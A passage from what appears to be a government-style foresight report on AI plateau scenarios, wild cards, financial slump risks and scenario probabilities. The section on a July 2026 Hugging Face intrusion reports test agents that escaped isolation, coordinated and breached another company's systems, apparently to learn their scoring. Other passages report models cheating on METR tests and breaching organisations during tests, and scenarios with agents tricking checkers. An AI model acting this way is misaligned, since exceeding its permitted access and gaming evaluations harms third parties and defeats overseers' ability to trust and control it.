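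The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, when general-purpose workstations from Sun and other companies could run Lisp nearly as fast for much less money. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and its larger rival Symbolics followed in 1993. AI software still worked and now cost less to run, so investors in these companies lost their money because of cheaper hardware rather than a plateau in AI capabilities.

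Expert systems were hard to maintain. By 1987 XCON had more than 6,000 rules, and its engineers had to change about half of them every year as the products changed. Such systems also failed badly on cases their rules didn't cover. Many companies closed their AI departments, and a new head of computing at DARPA cut AI funding sharply in the same period. The main Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 after spending about $400 million. Its engineers had built powerful parallel computers for logic programming, but no machine that could converse, and ordinary chips had improved so quickly that few companies wanted the specialized ones.

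Research continued under less fashionable names. Work on neural networks had revived in 1986 with an effective training method, and statistical methods steadily improved speech recognition. DARPA later claimed that one AI program, which scheduled transport for the 1991 Gulf War, had repaid the agency's thirty years of spending on the field. Investors' enthusiasm fully returned only after 2012, when neural networks began to beat other methods at recognising images. Measured by investor enthusiasm, the recovery took about 25 years, though buyers of speech software would have noticed progress throughout.

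Before each of the three slumps, people saw a demonstration or a narrow success and invested in the expectation of something much more general. Funding then fell much further than capabilities did, and each revival relied mostly on different methods from those that had disappointed. This complicates planning for a long plateau, because a different approach can succeed after one fails.

AI's past slumps are a poor guide to how a new one would unfold. A few agencies paid for most of the early work, so one committee could stop it. Developers now have hundreds of millions of users and growing revenue, and no single official's report could end their work. But they and their suppliers have borrowed heavily, so a new slump could hurt lenders who have nothing to do with AI research.

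### The hype cycle

Many planners take their idea of what follows a boom from the hype cycle, a curve the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. Expectations of a new technology rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", then climb a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity", where the technology has become ordinary and useful. Gartner places dozens of technologies on the curve each year.

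Gartner's analysts place technologies on the hype cycle by judgement, and nobody measures the vertical axis in a way that an outsider could repeat. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's Hype Cycle Approach* (2010), Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer criticised the method for combining the public's excitement and the technology's maturity in one line, even though excitement can collapse while the technology matures.

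Few technologies have followed the curve. Michael Mullany, an investor, reviewed Gartner's annual charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 and counted more than 200 technologies. Over 50 of them appeared in only one year, and only a handful moved along the curve roughly as expected. In August 2024 *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence, and that six in ten of those that enter the trough never leave it.

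If those two estimates refer to the same group, the fifth of technologies that complete the sequence are the four in ten that recover after entering the trough. About half of all the technologies would then enter the trough, and 30% of the total would stay there. The curve doesn't show the ones that stay, but they matter to a company borrowing to survive the trough. Neither estimate is rigorous, because someone has to decide what counts as a technology and when excitement has peaked.

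Gartner put generative AI in the trough of its hype cycle in August 2025, the same year ChatGPT reached 800 million weekly users. The placement may have fairly described the mood of managers who had paid for pilot projects, but planners could learn nothing from it about what the next systems would be able to do. The curve also doesn't account for a technology that is still improving rapidly when its buyers lose patience.

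### Claims of a limit in 2024 and 2025

Predictions that AI capabilities were about to level off became common in November 2024. The technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on its predecessor. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of building ever larger models, told Reuters that the gains from pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI released the new model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was expensive to run and worse than smaller reasoning models at many technical tasks.

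GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and many people were disappointed after more than two years of anticipation. Some users missed the warmer manner of an older model, and OpenAI restored that model within days. Several commentators took the reception as evidence that progress was ending.

The measurements didn't support them. GPT-5's time horizon was at least as long as METR's trend since 2019 implied. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computing power to train it than to train GPT-4.5, so its reception didn't show whether larger models still brought gains. Six months later Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, more than three times GPT-5's, and an early version of Mythos Preview soon reached at least 16 hours. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) described capabilities as still growing, particularly those of AI agents and of models that anyone can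 download.

Sutskever's observation about pre-training was reasonable, and Hobbs and colleagues also cite signs that larger models were bringing smaller gains than developers had expected. But those who inferred that AI as a whole would stop advancing were wrong, because developers had already begun training models to reason step by step, which brought new gains. Machine translation had also recovered through a change of method, but that took two decades. The recent recovery took months, probably because developers had the money and staff to pursue several approaches at once.

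A 2024 prediction that AI would stop improving at open-ended judgement has not clearly been proved wrong, because the most dramatic gains measured since then have been in software. Reasoning training works best where a computer can check the answer, and its gains seem to carry over to other work less well than the gains from pre-training did.

### "AI Disappoints" and "Plateau"

The UK's first plateau case was "AI Disappoints", one of the scenarios GO-Science wrote in 2023. In it, AI improves between the early 2020s and 2030, but more slowly than many people expected. Investors are disappointed and looking for the next big development, and uptake is mixed. The scenario scores 1 for capability, 2 for use and 4 for safety.

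The scenario's description of uptake still fits, but the rest went wrong early. Systems that could plan and carry out long tasks had appeared by 2026, which put capability above the bottom of the scale, and the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. Investors could still lose interest before 2030, but the systems would be much more capable than those the scenario describes.

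The Centre for Future Generations gave more reasons in its 2025 scenario "Plateau". Developers run out of high-quality text and find that artificial data is a costly and poor substitute. They train agents using programs that check whether a task has been completed, but the agents learn to trick these checkers, and each new field needs its own. Companies take years to fit AI into complicated work. A trade war and an economic downturn make investors cautious. Because the Centre lists these causes separately, readers can check which ones have occurred.

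Some of the scenario's predictions have come true. Coding agents have become a routine part of software work, as predicted by mid-2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in METR's tests much as the fictional agents trick their checkers. But in the scenario, analysts call an American recession overwhelmingly likely, and capabilities then level off by late 2026. The IMF instead expects the US economy to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Cheating by real agents has not stopped progress, so it was a weaker cause of a plateau than in the scenario.

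In "A bright winter", the scenario's milder ending, AI shares crash in mid-2027. Many start-ups close or turn to consulting, while the largest companies survive on their existing business. Investors cautiously return during 2028, a far quicker recovery than any of the historical ones. The Centre compares it to the dot-com crash, but the Nasdaq index took about fifteen years to regain its peak of March 2000, even though internet use kept growing. New companies might well find funding again after a year, but investors would probably need much longer to recover their losses, and a treasury that had been taxing their gains would probably need much longer to recover its revenue.

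### The OECD's stall and its two analogues

Progress Stalls, an OECD scenario by Hobbs and colleagues, separates AI capabilities from other factors more cleanly. Capabilities stay roughly at their 2025 level while companies keep refining products and finding uses for them. The stall could coincide with either a collapse in investment or high investment and broad public acceptance. Measured capabilities passed that assumed level almost as soon as the OECD published the scenario, at least on software tasks, but the same reasoning could apply to a stall at a higher level.

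Aircraft speed is the analogue for this case. Drag rises steeply as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and overcoming it takes a lot of fuel. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but few people would pay the fares. Speeds therefore plateaued because of a physical obstacle and because customers didn't value extra speed enough to cover the cost. AI has no known equivalent of the sound barrier. The "scaling laws" that relate a model's size to its performance are patterns in past data, and they neither predict a limit at a particular point nor rule one out. It is easier to imagine customers no longer paying for further improvement. For example, a tax office that can process routine returns reliably may not want a system that can do original mathematics.

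For the neighbouring case, Progress Slows, the team uses antibiotics as the comparison. Researchers found new ones rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s, then more slowly as they used up the easy finds. This seems closer to AI, where progress depends partly on a supply of ideas. Bacteria also became resistant to the old drugs, so the benefits shrank when discovery slowed. That should worry planners, because defences that rely on AI could lose value in a similar way if attackers kept learning after the systems stopped improving.

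The paper gives several separate reasons why AI progress could stall. Further increases in model size may bring diminishing gains. Training in reasoning may not carry over beyond mathematics and coding. Computing power and data may run short, or nobody may find important new methods. AI may also fail to make programmers more productive. In controlled trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, developers completed 26% more tasks with coding assistants. But in another trial, the assistants slowed experienced developers by about 20%, although those developers believed they had worked faster.

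Several of these arguments depend on what the systems are doing, which researchers disagree about. Some think the systems mostly memorise text and fill in the gaps between things they have seen. If so, their abilities could plateau until they can reason in a different way. Other researchers have found signs that the models use abstract concepts internally to make predictions, which suggests that they reason to some extent. But the same models still fail at systematic reasoning tasks that go beyond their training data, so it is still unclear where their abilities might plateau.

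The paper gives two reasons to doubt that progress will stall. Some useful new methods will probably appear within five years, as they have in the past, and scaling would still bring some progress even if the gains were disappointing. Most arguments for a stall are compatible with both points, so they support a slowdown better than a complete stop.

Suppose computing power, data and new methods each have a 1 in 5 chance of no longer improving AI by 2030. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them stop bringing improvement is 1 in 125. A stall is much more likely if one event can affect all three. A loss of funding could do this, because the same investors pay for the chips, the data and the researchers.

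The paper also has a variant, "AI as a Narrow Tool", that has matched events more closely. In it, systems get better at mathematics and coding while progress elsewhere stalls. Systems already handle longer software tasks than the variant allows, but METR found that the newest ones still do worse on work that needs judgement, so progress on that kind of work could still stall.

### "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier"

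Slow Burn, the Government Office for Science's successor to "AI Disappoints", describes much more capable AI. Progress continues until 2028, then slows because computing power runs short, current designs reach their limits, and good data is scarce for many specialised jobs. By 2030 AI writes nearly all code and does well-defined tasks as well as a competent human assistant, but people still sometimes have to step in. Even the lowest capability score is above the level of 2026 systems, so another two years of progress would not refute the scenario.

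A market correction comes in 2028. Credit and business investment in the UK contract and many start-ups collapse, but large technology companies hold up and the country avoids a recession. By 2030 the market has mostly recovered. Populist parties campaign against AI, which leads some organisations to avoid it. All four kinds of disappointment occur, but each is fairly mild.

Open Frontier has the same capability score and a correction in the same year, but for different reasons. Conflict between countries disrupts the chip supply and slows progress. Businesses switch to cheaper, downloadable models, and the leading developers lose much of their value. As with Lisp machines, investors lose money because customers have found something cheaper that works.

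Nobody can check either correction before 2028. The late date also limits their use as tests, because the scenarios end in 2030 and so show an official at most two years of slower progress. That is too short to show what happens when employers have five or ten years to catch up with systems that have stopped changing. The office's outlook to 2040 briefly covers some of this: organisations might adapt and displace more workers after all, a later breakthrough might catch institutions unprepared, and China might overtake the United States because it is good at putting existing technology to use.

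### If investors withdraw

Economists have begun to model a fall in AI investment separately from any limit on the technology. The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* warned that investment could fall and markets could drop abruptly even if AI raised productivity, because competition might reduce what developers can charge. Open Frontier is a story about the same mechanism.

By October the IMF had estimated the damage from an AI slump. *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) describes a scenario in which disappointment over productivity or profits causes a sharp drop in AI investment and asset prices, cutting world output by 1.1% and American output by 1.8% by 2028. IMF officials thought a global recession was unlikely even in that case. Trade would also suffer, because trade in AI goods grew by 29% between 2023 and 2025, compared with 8.3% for all trade.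 The IMF's main forecast already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, so this scenario represents a more severe slowdown.

In July the Bank of England estimated that a fall in AI shares could take up to 2.2 percentage points off British GDP, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). The British and American figures come from different models, so they don't show that the UK would suffer more. About 0.8 points of the British loss (36%) would come through share prices and about 1 point (nearly half) through bond markets, according to a Greek news report, reporter.gr's *Τράπεζα της Αγγλίας*.

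The bond-market effect matters most to a finance ministry. Expectations that AI will raise productivity now support forecasts of economic growth, and lenders rely on growth when judging whether a government can repay its debts. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* reports the Bank's September warning that government bonds, as well as AI shares, could suffer if those expectations fell. The ministry might then have to pay more to borrow just as it collected less tax. Slow Burn's claim that the UK avoids a recession also looks fairly optimistic beside the Bank's estimate. If the whole 2.2-point loss came in one year, the economy would shrink unless it had been on course to grow by more than that.

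AI shares fell in July 2026, and borrowers who had to sell made the fall worse, but it did not spread to core markets. On 13 October AI shares fell across Asia, and South Korea's main index closed 5.5% lower. Neither fall meant that investors had withdrawn. In November the Bank of England expected the largest technology firms to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds during the year, over twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). A planner should therefore watch how much developers can still borrow as well as their share prices.

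Some large technology companies also invest in AI developers that spend the money on the investors' own services. One disappointment could then reduce the expected profits of many firms at once. In EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026), Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, warns that markets may overvalue the returns, profits may arrive late, and public trust may weaken. Any of these could happen even if AI keeps improving.

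### What a plateau case needs

Scenario writers have mostly used the plateau as a reassuring contrast to faster progress. The OECD's version includes little about consequences. In the Centre for Future Generations' set, serious harm follows only in the ending where progress speeds up again and a more capable model escapes control. Slow Burn is the calmest of the British scenarios of 2026. Open Frontier is the exception, because attacks spread and many people lose their jobs even though progress has slowed. Officials should try that scenario first.

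A plateau scenario is testable when it states a cause, a date, the level at which capabilities settle, and what evidence would refute it.

| Scenario | Cause | Date | Level | Sign that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Data, weak agents, slow adoption and lost funding | Late 2026 | Described in words | Clear progress after 2026 |
| Progress Stalls | Any of several limits | Soon after 2025 | Twice GPT-5's time horizon | A horizon well above that level |
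| Slow Burn | Computing power, designs and data | After 2028 | Described in words | None before 2028 |

The entries in the last column are inferences from the stories. Progress Stalls has the vaguest cause, but its failure was easy to see because it has the clearest level.

A stronger plateau case for the finance ministry might start in mid-2027, when AI developers can no longer sell enough bonds to keep expanding their largest training runs, and better methods make up little of the difference. If the ministry's base case has held until then, the best system has a time horizon of about 175 hours, or a month of full-time work, and it stays near that level until 2030. The ministry could rule out the cause if bond sales rise through late 2027, and the plateau itself if two successive leading systems have horizons above 700 hours by the end of 2028. That threshold is four times the plateau level,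 to allow for METR's wide confidence intervals, and the base case would pass it in March 2028. If METR's tasks can't measure systems that capable, the ministry could instead count how many tax cases AI completes without correction.

The ministry then has to choose what the scenario assumes about adoption and public opinion. The worst assumption for its budget is that adoption continues. Employers spend three years installing systems that can already do much of a clerk's job, and those systems get cheaper as their developers compete for customers. Revenue from income tax on clerical wages and from tax on investors' gains falls, while the government pays more interest on its debt. A ministry that had treated the plateau as good news would have planned for AI to be a smaller problem from 2027 onwards.

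## Wild cards

Planners use the term "wild card" for an event that they think is unlikely in any given year but that can upset the base, breakthrough and plateau cases at once. For example, if a war stopped the supply of advanced chips, a finance ministry would have to rewrite all its cases, whatever it had assumed about the pace of AI.

### What counts as a wild card

*Wild Cards* (2001), an essay adapted from the futurist John Petersen's book *Out of the Blue*, sets four conditions for a wild card. The event directly affects people around the world, it can be highly disruptive, no single institution can control it, and it moves too fast for institutions to adapt as it happens. Petersen gives the movement of large numbers of women into paid work in the 1950s as a surprise that fails the last condition, because it changed families and economies slowly enough for both to adjust.

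*Wild cards, weak signals and organisational improvisation* (Mendonça, Cunha and colleagues, 2004) defines a wild card more loosely than Petersen does, as a sudden, unique incident that can become a turning point in a trend. This definition suits a ministry better, because a court ruling in one country could change the course of AI without meeting Petersen's global standard.

Unlike a pessimistic case, which describes a whole future and may be quite likely, a wild card is a single event, and it can be good. Petersen's examples include a source of cheap, clean and unlimited energy. Planners can also add a harmful wild card to an optimistic case to see how much of the good outcome survives.

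Wild cards also differ from black swans, which Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *The Black Swan* (2007) defines as events that have extreme effects, that people don't expect, and that they explain only afterwards. An event that a ministry has listed and thought about can't be a black swan for that ministry, though it may be one for everybody else. No list can cover black swans, so Mendonça, Cunha and colleagues recommend scanning for the surprises that leave early traces and building the ability to improvise in response to the rest. For a ministry, improvising might require a cash reserve and officials who already have the authority to spend it.

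### How planners find them

The most methodical way to find wild cards is to take each assumption in a plan and ask what could make it false. GO-Science suggests looking for three types of shock: a policy that people expect to work fails, something they expect to continue stops, or something they don't expect happens. The finance ministry could take each input in its base case (computing power, electricity, data and funding) and look for one event that would stop that input from growing.

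Planners also look for weak signals, early signs of a change that most people dismiss or overlook. Mendonça, Caraça and Kaivo-oja (2010) point out in *The Strategic Strength of Weak Signal Analysis* that these signs challenge how people already think, which helps explain why an organisation can have the information and not act on it. A third source is people outside the organisation and its usual advisers. Petersen expects the most useful ideas to come from outside the mainstream, though he gives no method for telling a far-sighted outsider from one who is wrong.

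Sorting the results by kind shows whether a list has gaps:

| Kind | Example | Assumption it would break |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | A new method matches the best systems with a tenth of the computing power | Only a few rich companies can build them |
| Accident or misuse | Thieves publish a leading developer's model | Developers control who uses their best systems |
| Geopolitical | A blockade of Taiwan stops exports of advanced chips | Computing power keeps growing |
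| Legal | A court orders developers to withdraw models trained on copied works | Developers can keep using the data they have |
| Financial | A large developer cannot refinance its debts and closes | Suppliers stay in business |

In 2023, GO-Science attached two wild cards to each of its five uncertainties. The ten include a sudden superintelligence, a leak of leading models, patents that stifle competition, and a breakdown in trade and cooperation between states. None is mainly financial, although central banks now worry about a fall in AI investment. Several of the wild cards are gradual, such as people becoming less sociable as AI meets their social needs, or a growing movement to avoid AI services. These could matter a great deal, but ministries would do better to track them as trends, because they would have years to respond.

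### A blockade of Taiwan in three cases

Planners apply each wild card to every main scenario and compare the results. GO-Science recommends asking whether the event would make each scenario more or less likely, how it would change conditions there, and how well the organisation could respond.

One wild card is a blockade that stops all chip exports from Taiwan throughout 2028. Taiwan supplied about 60% of the world's chips and 90% of the most advanced ones, according to figures GO-Science collected in 2023, though new factories elsewhere may have reduced those shares. A blockade would remove far more supply than the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, which closed several chip factories for months and affected a quarter of the world's production of silicon wafers, the discs manufacturers make chips from.

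In the ministry's base case, the time horizon grows from about 500 hours at the end of 2027 to about 3,500 hours at the end of 2028. If doublings take 2.3 times as long once computing power stops growing, as roughly estimated earlier, it reaches only about 1,200 hours by then, a delay of seven months. Developers could reduce the delay by moving chips from customers to research. AI services become scarce and expensive, so employers replace fewer clerks than the ministry expected.

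In a breakthrough case, AI systems may keep speeding up research using existing chips, though experiments must share the same chips. Companies that already own large data centres gain most of the profits and a lead that rivals cannot close by spending more. The blockade is more likely in this case, because a country that fears falling permanently behind has more reason to cut off its rival's chips.

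In the plateau case, capabilities have already levelled off, so a chip shortage has little effect on them. It does interrupt the spread of existing systems, which was the main threat to the ministry's revenue, so clerks keep their jobs and pay income tax for longer. Data centres that lenders had begun to see as bad investments become valuable again, but developers still waiting for chips may be unable to repay their loans.

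The effect on clerical wages therefore depends on the case. But cars, phones and medical equipment also need chips, and a recession caused by the shortage could easily cost the ministry more in its first year than any effect on clerks. In all three cases, the tax office also has to compete for scarce computing power. If it has already replaced its clerks with AI, it must pay whatever its supplier charges or process returns late.

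### DeepSeek, January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and came close to OpenAI's best public model on tests of mathematics and coding. A week later the American chip designer Nvidia lost 17% of its value, nearly $600 billion, in what was then the largest one-day loss for any company. Many investors had concluded that developers would need fewer chips if good models were cheap to train.

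DeepSeek had given an earlier signal in December 2024, when it published a cost of about $5.6 million for the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1. That figure, which excluded earlier research and experiments, had been public for a month before the market reacted.

"Unpredictable Advanced AI", one of the scenarios GO-Science prepared in 2023, contained part of this story. In it, a conflict disrupts the supply of chips, open-source developers learn to manage with less computing power, and late in the 2020s they overtake the large companies for a few weeks. The scenario correctly linked scarce chips to efficient, downloadable models, since American export controls had restricted the chips that DeepSeek could buy. But it featured independent developers instead of a Chinese company and put the breakthrough several years too late. It also included no fall in share prices, so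 a finance ministry could have learned something about competition from it but nothing about the market risk.

The AI boom continued after R1's release. Nvidia's shares were above their previous high by the end of June 2025, and the largest technology firms kept raising their spending on data centres. The financial shock lasted months, but the release had a longer effect on who could obtain capable models and on China's place in the competition. Planners had to revise their assumptions about both in every scenario.

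### The Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cyber abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026).

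METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI later paused some of its training, and in September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

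Earlier scenarios included most elements of an attack by a leading developer's agents on another company during a test. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", agents hijack other people's data and computing power because they put their goal ahead of any damage they cause, but they are open-source systems of the late 2020s. Agents in the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario also cheat, but only in training, where the cheating slows progress. Neither scenario includes such an attack, and the leak on GO-Science's list of wild cards comes from a security breach at an AI company.

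The weak signal was clearer than in DeepSeek's case. In June, METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests. An official who saw that result as a measurement problem could have asked what such a system would do if the information it needed was on someone else's computer.

The event was also probably too likely to count as a wild card. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Once two companies have had similar accidents within a few months, planners should move that kind of accident into their main cases. A much more damaging one, such as agents disabling a payment system, could remain a wild card.

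### Why unlikely events matter together

A ministry might reasonably ignore one event with a 3% chance of happening in a given year, but ten such events are harder to ignore. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%, in a year and 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or 70%, over four years. A four-year budget that assumes no surprises is therefore more likely than not to be wrong, even though each surprise is improbable.

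The 3% is only an illustration, and planners should compare any such figure with history. Ten events at 3% a year imply about three wild cards a decade. Writing around 2000, Petersen thought the crash of 1929 and the Depression that followed were probably the last fast, unexpected event to shake the world significantly. Such a list must either have odds that are too high or include smaller events than he had in mind. Most AI wild cards are smaller, and DeepSeek's release would not have met his standard.

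Wild cards on a list are rarely independent. In the extreme case, ten wild cards that each have a 3% chance per year always happen together. The chance of at least one is then only 3% in a year and 11% over four years, but any year with one has all ten.

In a more realistic example, one year in ten is a year of international tension. Each event has a 12% chance in a tense year and a 2% chance in any other year, so the average is still 3%. If the events are otherwise independent, their shared dependence on tension slightly lowers the chance of at least one in a year, from 26% to 24%, but raises the chance of three or more from 0.3% to 1.2%. A ministry that assumed full independence when setting its emergency reserve would probably save too little.

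One wild card can also cause another. In Petersen's example, an environmental disaster starts an epidemic, which leads to quarantines and then the collapse of the airlines. A blockade of Taiwan could similarly bankrupt an AI developer that had borrowed to buy chips. Even unrelated events do more damage when they come close together, because the first has already used up money and officials' time.

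### From a long list to a shared weakness

Officials have good reason to be impatient with wild cards. Anyone can add to the list, nobody can show that it is complete, and each entry is too unlikely to justify its own budget. A workshop can easily come up with fifty alarming possibilities without reaching a decision.

Planners can prepare for wild cards by looking for a weakness that several of them expose, instead of treating each one separately. Suppose the tax office relies on one company's AI system to process returns. It could lose that system, or face a much higher price for it, because of a blockade, a court order, a supplier's bankruptcy, or a theft that led the developer to suspend its service. If each event has a 3% chance of happening each year and the four are independent, the chance of at least one over four years is 39%. That is high enough to justify spending money on preparation,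 and the office doesn't need to know which event will happen. It could arrange to be able to switch to another supplier's model, practise the switch every year, and keep enough trained staff to process urgent returns by hand.

The method still depends on who wrote the list. If everyone in the workshop worries about suppliers, most of their wild cards will expose a dependence on suppliers, and the 39% will partly reflect that preoccupation. Some events don't involve this dependence. If a new technique made powerful AI ten times cheaper, criminals could use the same technology to file false claims while the tax office's system ran perfectly, and a second supplier would not prevent the fraud.

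## How to set probabilities for the cases

Once a finance ministry has a base case, a breakthrough case and a plateau case, its minister will ask how likely each one is. The answer affects how much money to hold back for each. The two official sets of AI scenarios don't include probabilities, and researchers have disagreed for at least 25 years about whether scenario writers should assign them.

### Why the OECD and the UK give no likelihoods

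Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine specialists in computing and robotics for the OECD's scenarios. The specialists expected AI in 2030 to have abilities that matched the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios, but they had little confidence in their predictions and all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. The team adds that its four scenarios don't cover every plausible future. For example, AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off, which would be Progress Continues at first and a stall later. Because the scenarios overlap and leave gaps, it doesn't make sense to divide 100% among them.

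The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of its five scenarios as outside the scope of its report. The scenarios overlap, because the office expects the real future to mix elements of them or move from one to another. The office wrote them to stretch officials' thinking, and a scenario chosen for that purpose may be less likely than one it left out.

These are good reasons not to put a number on each published story, but they are weaker reasons to avoid likelihood altogether. Neither team avoids it entirely. The OECD's specialists in effect ranked the two middle scenarios as more likely than the others, and the British office writes that AI systems "will likely" work more autonomously by 2030. One official may read "likely" as 60% and another as 90% without either noticing that they disagree.

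### The climate dispute

AI scenario writers have borrowed from climate research, where the argument over assigning probabilities to scenarios is older. The Centre for Future Generations, for instance, lists among its inspirations the pathways of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions in the 21st century and declined to say which were more likely. Part of the uncertainty came from unknown factors missing from the models, and the IPCC called this part "non-quantifiable and irreducible" in principle.

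The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in the journal *Nature* the following May. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001), he argued that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had led the work on the IPCC's scenarios, replied with Grubler in July. *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001) argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely.

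Two weeks later, climate modellers who needed probabilities for their own projections treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. Equal weights make the probability of an outcome depend on how many scenarios someone happened to write, so they are less neutral than they look. The five British AI scenarios, weighted equally, would give a 40% chance of slower progress and a 20% chance of a take-off. The OECD's four would give 50% and 25%, only because there are fewer scenarios in the set.

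Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, report that the main argument for probabilities is that if experts don't supply them, politicians will make up their own to suit their politics. They reply that politicians also tend to trust whichever expert estimates fit their values. Experts routinely underestimate uncertainty, and a precise figure may lead a government to prepare for too few outcomes. People also tend to treat any probability as a fact about the future, even when an analyst meant it only as a summary of assumptions.

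Lempert and colleagues reject probabilities only in some cases. Researchers can estimate how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases by comparing models with temperature records since 1856. They have no such record for the social and economic forces behind emissions, which change over time and affect one another. Similarly, past measurements give an AI planner some basis for estimating the doubling time of the time horizon, but very little for estimating how likely a court is to require a human signature on tax assessments.

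One proposal is to start with a policy and work out how likely a bad future would have to be before a different policy became better. Officials then only have to judge whether the real probability is above or below that level, which is often easier than agreeing on a figure.

In *Improving the way we think about projecting future emissions and energy use* (2008), Granger Morgan and David Keith argued that detailed scenarios without probabilities make people overconfident. Each added detail makes a story feel more likely and makes it harder to imagine other routes to the same outcome. They wanted analysts to estimate probability ranges for the quantities that a decision depends on.

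Readers mistook the emissions pathway RCP8.5 for "business as usual". A stated probability might have prevented the mistake, which supports Morgan and Keith's case for giving one. Any budget also implies some weighting of the cases, and a ministry that reserves nothing for a breakthrough has treated its probability as close to zero. The ministry should write its weights down so that other people can challenge them. But Lempert and colleagues are right that a single precise figure would mislead, so the ministry should give a range and its reasons with each number.

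### Which cases can carry a probability

The chance that two things both happen can't be greater than the chance of either one. A story that makes 20 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, has a 0.8²⁰ chance of being right in every detail, or about 1%. *AI 2027* makes far more than 20 claims, so the chance that every detail is right is practically zero, as it is for any story with as much detail. That low probability is almost no evidence about whether AI progress will speed up, because a speed-up could happen in many other ways.

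A probability should therefore go on a broad class of futures, of which the story is one example. The classes must not overlap, and together they must cover everything that could happen. The Government Office for Science comes close by grouping its five scenarios into three trajectories. In these, by 2030 AI either outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most people at most of them, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them. A planner would still have to define the boundaries between the trajectories.

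A numerical measure makes the boundaries between classes clear. In the finance ministry's base case, the best system's 50% time horizon is between 250 and 1,200 hours at the end of 2027. The ministry can make that range one class, and add a slower class below 250 hours and a faster class above 1,200. Every possible horizon then belongs to exactly one class. The earlier plateau case, where the horizon settles near 175 hours, is one story in the slower class.

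After setting probabilities for the classes, a ministry can add a consequence by multiplying the probability of a class by the chance of the consequence in that class. If the slower class has a 30% chance, and employers have a 40% chance of adopting AI quickly when progress is slow, the chance of slow progress with quick adoption is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. Each further condition makes the number smaller and usually less reliable, so a ministry should add only those that would change its plan. Wild cards, such as a blockade or a bankruptcy, don't get a share of the 100% because they could happen in any class.

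### A survey that gives probabilities

The most thorough attempt to put probabilities on AI scenarios is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute. It surveyed five groups about the US economy between October 2025 and February 2026. The analysis covers 69 economists, 27 AI experts from industry, 25 AI experts from policy research, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

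The team described three levels of AI capability for the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Does years of research in months or days |
| Software | Handles half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Handles almost all freelance jobs that take a person five days | Surpasses all freelance engineers |
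| Robots | Can unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Can help in any home or factory |

A system counted as having an ability only if it could perform the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The descriptions covered capabilities, not adoption, so a forecaster could expect rapid progress and still doubt that many employers would use the systems.

Forecasters then gave the probability that a panel of experts would choose each description as the best overall match for AI in 2030. Some description must be the closest, so this wording avoids overlaps and gaps, but it does so by grouping very different futures under the same description. If AI surpassed every programmer but robots could barely load a dishwasher, the panel might choose any of the three descriptions.

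| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, reports that AI experts on average gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%. Every group's average was lowest for rapid progress. But opinions varied widely within each group. The middle half of AI experts gave slow progress anywhere from 16.5% to 60%.

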